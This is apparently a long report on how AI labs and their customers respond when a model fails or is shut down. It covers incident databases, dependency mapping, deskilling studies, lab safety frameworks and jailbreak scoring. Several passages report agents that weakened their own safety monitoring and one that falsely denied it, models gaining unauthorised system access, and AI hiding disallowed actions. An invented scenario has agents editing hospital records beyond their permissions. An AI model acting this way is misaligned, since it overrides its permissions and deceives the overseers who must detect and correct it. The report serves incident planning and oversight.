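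AIM repeats events partly because it adds articles to an entry for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that later coverage is likely to become a separate event. Two of the eight entries are dated July 28, so AIM's check for matching events can also miss same-day duplicates. The summaries can also be inconsistent. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) describes breaches at other companies but adds that no agents left OpenAI's network. AIID's editors avoid much of the duplication by attaching later articles, lawsuits and official findings to the original incident.

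Hazards also inflate AIM's total. Eight of the sixteen newest entries in mid-September were hazards, and six of those were warnings, plans or debates. One records a bank chief executive's speech about the risks of AI, and another records an argument about whether AI could cause Bitcoin to crash. These entries may interest policymakers, but they involved no failure to respond to.

Press coverage affects both databases. AIID's *Initial Collection Methodology* explains that US airlines must by law report accidents and incidents to the aviation regulator, while the database had to start with AI failures that had become notorious. Some places now legally require certain AI incidents to be reported to authorities, but a public database can use only what becomes public. Atherton and McGregor expect rich countries, famous companies and English-language reporting to be overrepresented. An editor's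 curiosity can also affect what is recorded. AIID's summer batch includes a cluster from Kosovo because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and worked backwards through the local press.

Near misses are scarce for related reasons. AIID accepts a near miss if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a worker cutting the power to a dangerous robot. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually doesn't count. This rule is reasonable for a database of harms, but it excludes some of the best evidence about whether shutdown mechanisms work. If a lab catches a failing model before anyone outside notices, editors may have no public source to use.

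AIID also normally excludes ordinary outages, however many people report them, unless there is evidence of a serious consequence such as interrupted emergency care. AIM has an entry for the September 3 outages, the one that wrongly treats Gemini's failure as confirmed. Customers find out whether their fallback works during an outage, so AIID's rule also leaves out most of what they could teach one another.

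A recorded count therefore depends on at least three things:

*recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × chance that a harm gets recorded*

Neither database's counts can show which lab is safer or whether AI is becoming more dangerous, because neither database measures use or the chance that an incident is recorded. If one lab has 40 recorded incidents and another has 10, but the first has twenty times as many users, the second has five times as many recorded incidents per user. If journalists also cover the first lab's failures more closely, the real difference is even larger.

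The OECD also divides its incident counts by the number of AI events in the news, and that ratio has declined. This corrects for the growth of AI news, but it doesn't measure how much people use AI. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (OECD, 2026) interprets the data more safely by grouping the reports into 14 themes and tracking how media coverage shifts among them.

### Whether to copy aviation's near-miss reports

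Aviation has a separate system for reporting near misses. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US aviation regulator, the FAA. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send in confidential reports, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing them. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person who committed it reports it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

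There is a strong case for having engineers report near misses to a neutral body, because AI incident databases are weakest on near misses and the details of the response. Near misses should be more common than disasters, and the people who handled them know when the alarm went off, which switch failed and whom they couldn't reach. Journalists rarely learn these details. Engineers are also more likely to admit that they spent twenty minutes trying to use an AI assistant that was down if they are reporting to a body that cannot fine their employer.

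Removing names can hide who sent an aviation report because many airlines fly similar aircraft, but only a few labs develop frontier models, so a detailed account of a failure might identify the lab. It might also describe a weakness that attackers could use before the lab fixes it. Protecting labs from penalties is also risky, because a lab could report a serious failure confidentially to soften the consequences. Voluntary reports still can't be used to calculate incident rates, because nobody knows how many people didn't report.

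*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reviews nine safety-critical industries and focuses on which organisations receive reports and under what rules. Those choices probably matter more for AI than the design of the reporting form. The recipient would have to be independent of the labs and their regulators, and able to withhold technical details until a fix is ready. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. That seems better than copying only the aviation system, which was designed to supplement compulsory accident reports.

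Such a system would take money and trust to build. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted rated incident sharing highly for importance but placed it only sixth for cost-effectiveness. AIID could add some response fields much sooner, since its editors already collect part of the information.

### Fields that would help a planner

Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, propose standard components for mandatory reports, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used. Those records help investigators find the cause. For response planning, six more fields would cover most of what is missing:

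- **Times:** when the fault began, when someone noticed, when the harm stopped and when normal service returned, with "unknown" as a permitted answer.
- **Detection:** who or what noticed first, such as a lab's monitor, a customer or an outsider.
- **Notices:** who told whom, through which channel, and when the recipient read the message as well as when the sender sent it.
- **Shutdown:** what the responders switched off, who decided, and whether the switch worked.
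- **Fallback:** what people used instead, whether it worked, and whether it relied on the same supplier.
- **AI in the response:** which of the responders' own tools used the failed model, and what they did without them.

The last field is the least familiar and would be the hardest to fill from news reports, but it is the only one of the six that would directly reveal a circular dependency. An explicit "unknown" is useful because a blank could mean that nothing happened, that nobody knows, or that the editor didn't look. Even a few dozen complete entries would be more useful to a planner than thousands with no dates, though they wouldn't show how often responses fail.

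### Do the databases need AI themselves?

The published method for AIM, the OECD's AI incident monitor, uses OpenAI models to select events, label them and merge duplicates. The OECD describes no substitute if those models are unavailable. A short outage should do little damage, because the process runs once a day on events from one to four days earlier and could probably catch up. A suspension lasting weeks would be more serious. The OECD might be able to return to the older machine-learning methods it used to classify events until November 2024, if it has kept them in working order.

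A model that runs but makes poor judgements would be harder to notice, since entries would keep appearing. There is also a risk of bias, because OpenAI's models decide whether a story about OpenAI's own agents is an incident, a hazard or irrelevant. The eight Hugging Face entries suggest that the models don't simply leave out such stories, but don't rule out subtler bias.

AIID depends on AI much less. Its editors can read a source, search for duplicates and write a record by hand, and Atherton and McGregor require them to check any AI-generated date or quotation against the source. Losing a language model would delay the MIT labels and slow some research, but editors could still add new incidents. Anyone can also download the whole database, so a response team can keep a copy to search offline.

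## Finding where the response itself depends on AI

Since the incident databases have little on this, a lab or customer has to search its own plan for circular dependencies. It can do this by listing each repair task and what it needs, then what those things need in turn, and looking for any chain of dependencies that leads from "restore the model" back to the model.

### How a repair gets stuck

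In October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for about seven hours. According to Data Center Dynamics, a maintenance command meant to check network capacity cut every link between Facebook's data centres. A checking tool should have blocked the command, but it had a bug. Facebook's DNS servers, which turn a web name into a network address, were set up to stop announcing themselves to the internet if they could not reach the data centres. When the links were cut, the servers kept working but nobody could find them.

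Many of the engineers' investigation tools needed the same DNS servers. Facebook sent people to the data centres to fix the routers, but the security systems controlling access had failed with the network, and the routers were deliberately hard to modify, even by hand. Facebook (2021) acknowledged that the damage to its internal tools had slowed diagnosis and repair.

Santosh Janardhan, the company's vice-president of infrastructure, still thought the tighter security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. His argument applies to AI labs too, because attackers can also use any backup access set up for engineers.

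In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike stopped about 8.5 million Windows computers from starting (Miller, 2024, *BitLocker Recovery Issues Revealed During CrowdStrike Outage*). The repair was to restart each machine in safe mode and delete one file, but many organisations encrypt their disks with Microsoft's BitLocker, which requires a recovery key first. In *BitLocker recovery in Microsoft environments using Active Directory and GPOs* (2024), CrowdStrike told administrators to retrieve the key from a Microsoft directory. Some couldn't, because the outage had also taken down the server that held their keys or the login system they needed to reach it.

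A workaround that let people start safe mode without unlocking the disk appeared on social media. A day after the failure, CrowdStrike's *BitLocker recovery without recovery keys* (2024) described a similar procedure, which the company labelled experimental. In TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*, a researcher who tried the workaround on a virtual machine said it worked, though users still needed a valid login and, on some machines, a PIN. Using an offline copy of the recovery keys would have been much simpler.

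An AI lab could lose its logins or keys in the same way. The failed system may also be the one that normally reads the logs, writes the fix and checks it, which is a newer problem.

### How much repair work now runs on models

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Claude also reviews proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can be merged. Without Claude, Anthropic would lose the usual author of a fix and one of its reviewers at the same time. The 80% figure is weaker evidence of dependence than it looks, though, because existing code keeps running when the model is off and engineers may still be able to write more.

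Its account of a live incident is more directly relevant. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally take two to three days. The company chose the example, so it is unlikely to be typical, but a response plan that assumes two-hour diagnoses could be wrong by days if Claude is unavailable.

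AI also leads some of the research. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports a figure that Anthropic released in September with its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also proposes tracking how well people oversee the actions of AI agents. A response planner would also want to measure how much of the work could continue with the agents switched off.

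OpenAI's reliance looks similar. In a guide to how its staff use the coding tool Codex, OpenAI quotes an on-call engineer who pastes an error trace into Codex and asks where the login code is. More recently, OpenAI reported that Codex produces 99.8% of the output tokens (the small pieces of text that models generate) inside the company. That figure is a share of what the company's AI tools write, so it doesn't show how much of the company's work needs AI.

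Some code may also have no human author to call. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product in which Codex wrote every line, including the tests, the documentation and the tools for observing the system. That software would keep running if Codex stopped, but anyone repairing it by hand would be starting with code no colleague had written. Emma Tang, who heads a data infrastructure team at OpenAI, told Every that proposed code changes had risen five- to tenfold in a year, and that a meaningful share came from non-technical parts of the company.

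Monitoring increasingly depends on AI too. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic runs monitors based on these tools on its live systems, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. A lab should therefore check whether its monitors need the suspended model, or a closely related one, to interpret what they find.

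### Drawing the map

A small group can draw a first version in a day or two, using the records of a recent incident.

1. List every task in the first 24 hours, including dull ones such as opening a locked room or finding a phone number. Give each task a deadline.
2. For each task, write down the tool, the model behind it, the provider of that model, the login system, and a named person who can do the task without AI.
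3. Remove one provider at a time, starting with the lab itself. Mark each task as continuing, slowing down or stopping, and compare the slower time with the deadline.
4. Do the same for the login system and the cloud host. Then remove all the model providers at once, since three of them failed together on September 3.
5. Keep a copy of the map that people can open when all of these are down.

Customers can apply the same method to their own business processes.

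The second step usually takes longest, because much of the AI is inside products that people don't think of as AI. A chat program may summarise the incident channel for people who join late. At Anthropic, the first responder for failed software tests is a version of Claude that engineers call up in Slack. Ticketing software may sort customers' messages and draft replies, internal search may answer questions as well as list documents, and translation may run on a model that the vendor has never named. Security monitoring may use a model to filter the alerts that people see. On-call software, which alerts engineers to incidents, is adding AI too. Grafana Labs' *Create a better reliability culture with AI + Grafana Cloud IRM* advertises AI at every stage of an incident.

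For each product, the lab should ask the vendor which model the product uses, who hosts that model, and what the product does when the model is unavailable. An on-call tool that normally uses a model to group alerts might send them all ungrouped, which would be annoying, or hold them until the model is back, in which case responders could sleep through the incident.

Purchase records won't show every use of AI. *SoK* uses the term "shadow AI" for unapproved or undocumented use, and its examples include troubleshooting and incident analysis. Staff are more likely to admit to it if they are asked what they would miss without AI and nobody gets into trouble for the answer.

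The table applies the method to the invented lab that stopped its main model at 9:10. The numbers are illustrative. "Own" means the lab's suspended model, and "rival" means a model from another provider.

| Task | Tool and model | Login | Who can do it without AI | Time with AI | Time without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call in staff | On-call software; rival | Separate | Duty manager with a phone list | 5 min | 15 min |
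| Cut the agents' access to customers' databases | Admin console; none | Company | Two platform engineers | 15 min | 15 min |
| Confirm the fault | Chat assistant; own | Company | Two platform engineers | 20 min | 1.5 hours |
| Search logs for altered records | Coding agent; own | Company | One database engineer | 30 min | 8 hours |
| Check 1,000 other sessions for harm | Monitor; own | Company | Six safety staff | 10 min | 7 hours |
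| Write a fix | Coding agent; own | Company | Three engineers | 2 hours | 16 hours |
| Review and merge the fix | Automated reviewer; own | Company | Release manager, if allowed to override the reviewer | 20 min | 3 hours |
| Brief the board | Office assistant; rival | Company | Chief of staff | 30 min | 2 hours |
| Answer 2,000 customers | Ticketing software; rival | Company | Eight support staff | 1 hour | 12 hours |
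| Translate the public notice | Translation service; unknown | Separate | Nobody named | 10 min | Unknown |

Without the lab's own model, four tasks become much slower. A fifth, merging the fix, stops completely unless the release manager has permission to bypass the automated reviewer. That permission takes almost no effort to grant in advance, but would be hard to arrange at three in the morning.

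The log search may be more urgent than the fix, although writing the fix has the largest delay in hours. The model is already off, so a late fix mainly delays its return, while the hospital is waiting for the search. With AI, the lab could confirm the fault and finish the search by 10:00, but by hand it would need until 6:40 in the evening, after more than one drug round. The lab should therefore write and test its log queries beforehand, so that the database engineer only has to fill in dates and customer names.

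Removing the company login would do even more damage, stopping eight of the ten tasks. One of them is cutting the agents' access to customers' databases, the only task in the table that uses no model. A map that covered only AI tools would not have shown that this task depends on the login. The lab could keep a separate, closely guarded emergency login for the admin console, accepting the security risk that Janardhan had in mind.

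The map also has a blind spot of its own. It finds tasks that stop, but some may carry on and go wrong. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes a more thorough method from aviation and other hazardous industries. Analysts take each instruction that a person or program can give, such as "shut down the model", and ask how it could cause harm in four ways:

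- nobody gives the instruction;
- somebody gives it when it is the wrong thing to do;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it lasts too long or ends too soon.

Applying these questions to the table would reveal a monitor that keeps reporting "no harm found" after a fault has made it unreliable, and software that restarts the model while engineers are still collecting evidence.

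Google tried the method on the reliability of its own services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects and judged that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Hindsight may have inflated that estimate, but the effort was small. A lab could start with the simple map and save the fuller analysis for its shutdown controls, monitors and restart.

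### A suspect model should not investigate itself

When a model is running but may be faulty, responders should investigate without it, mainly because the fault may also affect the investigation. Using the model would often be quicker, since it has already processed the code and everyone has it open.

Suppose the agents in the invented case changed hospital records because the model had wrongly learned to treat permission to read a database as permission to edit it. If an engineer gives the same model the logs and asks it to list any unauthorised changes, it may repeat the mistake and report none, even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

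A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are 100 harmful edits, and an independent checker misses one in ten, leaving 10 undetected. The suspect model is just as good in general but can't recognise 80 of the edits as harmful. It also misses one in ten of the other 20, leaving 82 undetected. Running it again would help with the two random misses but not with the 80.

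A model may also slant its findings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company blames failures in its operational security, as well as the models' "motivated reasoning" and their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A model with either problem would be a poor investigator, particularly if its task is to restore the service. Lindsey adds that Claude and other AI systems have attempted to cover up disallowed actions. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the systems monitoring them.

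Asking the model why it acted as it did does not help much either. A new session normally has no memory of the one under investigation, so its answer is a guess from the same logs a person could read. The reasoning the model wrote down when it acted is better evidence, but such reasoning is becoming less complete. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Inspecting a model's internal activity does not rely on its own account, but the inspection tools may also use a model, so they belong on the map.

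The best objection to ruling out the model is that it could add hours while people are being harmed. In the table, searching the logs by hand takes sixteen times as long. A model from another provider can recover some of that time by reading the logs, if the lab has approved this beforehand and the logs can lawfully be sent there. An earlier version known to be good can also help, though it may share weaknesses with the suspect one. If only the suspect model is available, people can limit it to work they can easily check, such as drafting a log query that an engineer reads and runs. They should not give it access to change the logs or let it decide that the search is complete.

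Engineers will still have to run the suspect model to reproduce the fault, but they will test it in isolation and judge its behaviour themselves rather than trust its conclusions.

Even an AI model that is working normally can misdiagnose an incident, as Palcuie shows with examples from his own work in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*. In one example, summarised by daily.dev, Claude mistook a broken cache (a store of results kept for reuse) for a shortage of computing capacity. A team that believed it would have added machines and left the fault in place. Palcuie also found Claude's incident reports readable but shallow, and thought it lacked the knowledge people gain from running a system for years.

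### Can people still do the work unaided?

The fourth column of the table lists people on the assumption that they can still do the job. According to daily.dev, Palcuie warned that relying on AI too heavily may weaken engineers' skills. Anthropic quoted one employee who had not personally written any code for about five months, and another who described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are anecdotes, but studies of other kinds of work suggest that the worry is reasonable.

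The closest evidence on experienced workers comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. It compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload might explain part of the drop.

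Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they had. The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that are usually automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. The sample was small, but the finding is relevant because an incident responder's job is much closer to recognising a failed instrument than to holding an aircraft level.

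Software engineers may also never build the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 mostly junior engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. Those with AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it, and the gap was largest on debugging questions. The study measured learning over a single short task, so it can't show what happens to a senior engineer over several years. But it suggests that a lab shouldn't expect its newest staff to become the people in the fourth column just by working there.

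None of these studies tested people responding to an AI outage, and the size of the loss there is unknown.

The usual reply is that teams with AI are faster on most days. This is a good argument, because most incidents happen while the tools are working, and shorter incidents do less harm. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The exact gain is hard to determine. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

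Staff estimates are higher, but they are weaker evidence. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) criticised a different staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people find it hard to make this kind of estimate accurately.

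Even if the fourfold figure were accurate, it would support using AI on ordinary days but would not show how well the same people manage without it. A lab can keep the tools and set aside some time to practise working without them. Facebook had rehearsed recovering from a major outage before 2021, and once its engineers finally got into the data centres, they used what they had learned in those drills to restore the service without further trouble.

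Beside each name in the map's fourth column, the lab can add the date when that person last did the task without AI. If the date is missing or two years old, the lab can't count on that person's skill. A task with only one name is also fragile, since that person may be asleep or on holiday, and nobody can spend the same eight hours both searching logs by hand and explaining the results to customers.

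## What AI labs have committed to do in an emergency

A hospital that relies on an AI lab will probably never see any map the lab makes of its own dependence on AI, so it has to judge the lab's readiness by its public promises. Most of those promises are in safety frameworks, which explain how labs look for catastrophic risks in their models and what they do about them. Labs wrote these frameworks mainly to decide whether to train or release a new model, but someone who has to stop a running model needs to know who has the authority to do it, how quickly it must happen and whom to tell.

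### What the documents contain

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers how the company tracks dangerous capabilities. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets Californian and European law, and includes a section on incidents. When it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, OpenAI (2026) still called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach.

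The Chinese lab Z.ai has not published a framework, so the table uses its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

| Question | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, governance framework | Z.ai, survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the plan? | Capability thresholds and regular risk reports; silent on incidents | A possible safety incident noticed by software, staff, users, regulators or the press | A written threshold, with no details |
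| Who may order a shutdown? | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on deployment; silent on emergencies | Silent | A named incident commander runs the response; silent on who can stop a model |
| How fast? | Silent | Silent | Return to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours |
| Who hears about it? | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, receive risk reports; silent on incidents | Internal teams, then authorities within legal deadlines | Government agencies, through a 24-hour protocol |
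| Does the lab promise drills? | Silent | Silent | Reports at least one full live drill in the past year |
| Does any step work without the lab's own models? | Silent | Silent | Silent |

Z.ai's answers are the most specific, but they are the weakest kind of evidence. Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) listed statements about emergency response and asked companies to select all that applied, and Z.ai's answers repeat those statements almost word for word. The company may well have run a drill and tested a 12-hour rollback, but the survey didn't require it to describe either one.

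OpenAI answered the same question in its own words, reporting that it could quickly roll back to an earlier model worldwide and restrict what a model can do, for example by cutting off its tools. It also has response leads and on-call staff across several functions. It had already used a rollback after finding that an update to its GPT-4o model flattered users too much. That rollback is better evidence than a selected statement, though OpenAI did not say how long it took. The fault was also in how the model spoke to users, so engineers had little reason to fear that the model had damaged their logs.

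The last row of the table matters most here, and it is empty for every lab. The survey didn't ask about it either, so a lab could have selected every statement on the list while planning to rely on its own model for the whole response.

OpenAI's section on incidents includes some ways to report a problem that don't need AI. Employees, customers, regulators and journalists can all make reports. The framework doesn't explain how staff would then sort and investigate those reports if their usual tools were down.

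### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on critical capability levels, the points at which a model could become seriously dangerous without extra protection. In version 3.0, the company "aims" to share information with governments if a model reaches one of these levels and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, where sharing would help make AI safer. This leaves the company to judge whether the risk is material, whether its protections cover it, and whether telling the government would help. It could reasonably spend days on any of these judgments.

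It is also unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a model against the wishes of its executives. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to June 3, recommends that the company appoint an executive risk officer and establish clear authority for such decisions. It advises OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews risky releases. An incident commander at either company would want to know in advance whether an executive could reverse a shutdown.

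The institute's 2025 review found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Meta or xAI, and no commitment from either company to tell governments when a model crosses a danger threshold. The 2026 index adds that xAI has no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment. An on-call engineer can't use xAI's thresholds to decide when to switch something off, though the thresholds may still be useful for research.

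The institute's grades for safety frameworks are a poor guide to emergency readiness. Anthropic has the highest grade (B-), followed by OpenAI (C+), Google DeepMind (C), Meta (C-), xAI (D) and Z.ai (D-). Z.ai ranks last because the institute mostly grades published plans for catastrophic risk, and Z.ai has none. But a customer who wanted to know how fast a lab could withdraw a bad model would learn more from Z.ai's survey answers than from Anthropic's policy.

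### Would the 9:10 shutdown count?

The agents' unauthorised changes to customers' databases probably would not trigger the main frameworks. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in losses in a single incident. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Altered medication records at one hospital could kill someone and still fall far below either threshold.

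OpenAI handles smaller events through a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan. According to its governance framework, the plan has a broad scope and covers how to judge severity, alert internal teams, contain an incident and find the root cause. The 9:10 shutdown would probably fall under it. The framework only summarises the plan, and the summary leaves out who decides and how quickly. OpenAI "may" conduct a review afterwards if needed, but doesn't commit to one.

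In December 2025, Anthropic also announced a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's new law, which it said covers its response to safety incidents, among other subjects. Anthropic may therefore have incident procedures that are missing from its best-known safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Someone who reads only that policy will learn almost nothing about what the company would do in an emergency.

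### What Anthropic took out of its policy

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, contained more on this than the current version. In a clause headed "Readiness", the company promised to develop procedures for pausing training when a model reached a capability threshold, responding to a security breach involving model weights (the files that make up a trained model), and dealing with severe jailbreaks or vulnerabilities in a model already in use. The procedures for jailbreaks and vulnerabilities included restricting access in an emergency that the company could not fix any other way. Anthropic also promised to run exercises.

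Under the old policy, if a model needed stronger protections than Anthropic could provide, and temporary measures were not enough, the company would replace it with a less capable model. In version 2.2, Anthropic also promised to notify the US government when a model needed more than the basic level of protection.

None of these commitments is in version 3.4. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and says in the new introduction that it wants to focus the policy on its most central measures against catastrophic risk and cover other obligations in separate documents. It may therefore have moved its incident procedures rather than abandoned them. In June it sent Fable's users to Opus 4.8, which is almost exactly what the old fallback clause described. But the government had ordered Fable's withdrawal, so this doesn't show that Anthropic would have done the same on its own.

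GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pause commitments.

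That argument has some force for decisions about training the next model, but much less in an emergency. If a lab's agents are altering hospital records, leaving them running because a competitor might also have faulty agents helps nobody. Version 3.4 doesn't distinguish between these cases, but a lab could keep its conditions on long pauses and still promise unconditionally to stop a model that is actively doing harm.

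Anthropic's monitoring plans also depend on AI. Under version 3.4, the company intends to collect logs of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. An earlier plan on its policy page, which Anthropic (2026) describes as non-binding, was to have a small Claude model scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a larger Claude model. A fault affecting all Claude models could disable the monitors in both plans, so they belong on the company's dependency map.

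Version 3.4 recommends that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, developers should consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. This resembles the rule that a suspect model should not investigate itself, but it applies to risk assessment rather than incident response. It is also one of a set of industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to follow unless other developers do too.

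### How an outside evaluation scored the frameworks

The most detailed outside comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025). It scores 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions. Each score comes with the reasoning behind it, quotations from the framework and a suggested improvement, so a company can dispute a specific judgement.

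The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and these combined best practices was widest in governance, at 20% versus 75%. Governance also matters most in an emergency, because it includes who makes decisions. One of the criteria covers how staff escalate an incident to someone with more authority. At least one company, NVIDIA, mentions safety drills in its public framework.

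Companies could probably improve their governance scores with fairly little effort. A lab can write down who is authorized to switch off a model, including overnight. Paperwork won't solve technical problems such as measuring whether a model is deceptive, which a lab may not know how to do.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether a document contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. A lab with excellent private procedures would score badly if its public framework was vague, and a lab could score well by promising drills it never held. The percentages measure how much an outsider can hold a company to, which is useful for a regulator or customer but doesn't predict how the company would perform in an emergency.

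Several of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic has replaced the policy behind its 34% score and revised the new one four times. OpenAI has added its governance framework. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index also lists Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the companies that have published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but it found that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear authority for decisions.

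### A proposed score for jailbreaks

The June suspension led to a more practical proposal. Officials and Anthropic had no common scale for judging the Fable jailbreak. When it restored the model, Anthropic proposed scoring each new jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what other available tools, including weaker AI models, can already do.
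- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack the same technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a real attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners are helping to draft the full version. The June proposal describes what would make each score low or high, but has no numerical scale and no rule for combining the four scores.

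An invented case shows why the rule matters. A researcher finds a prompt that makes a model write a working attack on one brand of hospital heating controller. No other available model can do this, and the prompt works on the first try. The researcher reports it privately. On a made-up scale of 1 to 5, the prompt might score 4 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 5 for ease and 1 for discoverability, for a total of 11 out of 20. The next morning, someone posts the prompt on a public forum. Discoverability rises to 5 and the total to 15, although the model has not changed.

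If the lab adds up the scores, this jailbreak becomes much more urgent overnight. If it reserves its fastest response for jailbreaks that score at least 4 on every criterion, this one never qualifies because it works against only one product, even though a hospital with that heating controller could still be harmed. The lab would need to choose a rule before an incident and rescore each jailbreak whenever the facts change.

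For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is using to devastate power grids or banks. It is also creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. These are Anthropic's clearest commitments on speed in any of these documents, and they would have been useful in June, when the news came on a Friday afternoon.

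However, the time limit Anthropic promised starts only when the company confirms the severity. In June, it had to try the technique on other models to judge capability gain, and it spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and partners. It could take that long because Fable was already off. If a dangerous model were still running, a lab would also need a time limit for confirming the severity, or a rule for acting before it is sure.

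It is also unclear whose score would count. If Anthropic had scored the jailbreak of its own model in June, it would presumably have given it a low score for capability gain, because every other model it tested could write the same exploit. Officials might have rejected that score, but they would at least have been arguing about a specific test.

The criteria would not help with the 9:10 shutdown because they are for scoring jailbreaks, and nobody tricked the lab's agents into changing hospital records. The round-the-clock team might not hear about it, because a hospital with strange entries in its database would probably contact customer support. Labs need a similar scale for harm that a model causes without an attacker, and round-the-clock staffing for the channels customers use to report it.

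### What the labs did in practice

OpenAI has published a growing number of cases in which its own agents misbehaved. Fortune counted 19 by October 16, 2026, most of them from May or June. This goes beyond the company's governance framework, in which OpenAI commits to report to the authorities where the law requires it, but not to publish case histories. As with the incident databases, the total alone is a poor guide to how often things go wrong or how well the lab responds.

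Four days later, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI's framework lists automated monitoring as one of the ways the company would detect an incident. These cases show that an incident can begin with the loss of that monitoring, so reports from staff and customers matter more than their place in the framework suggests.

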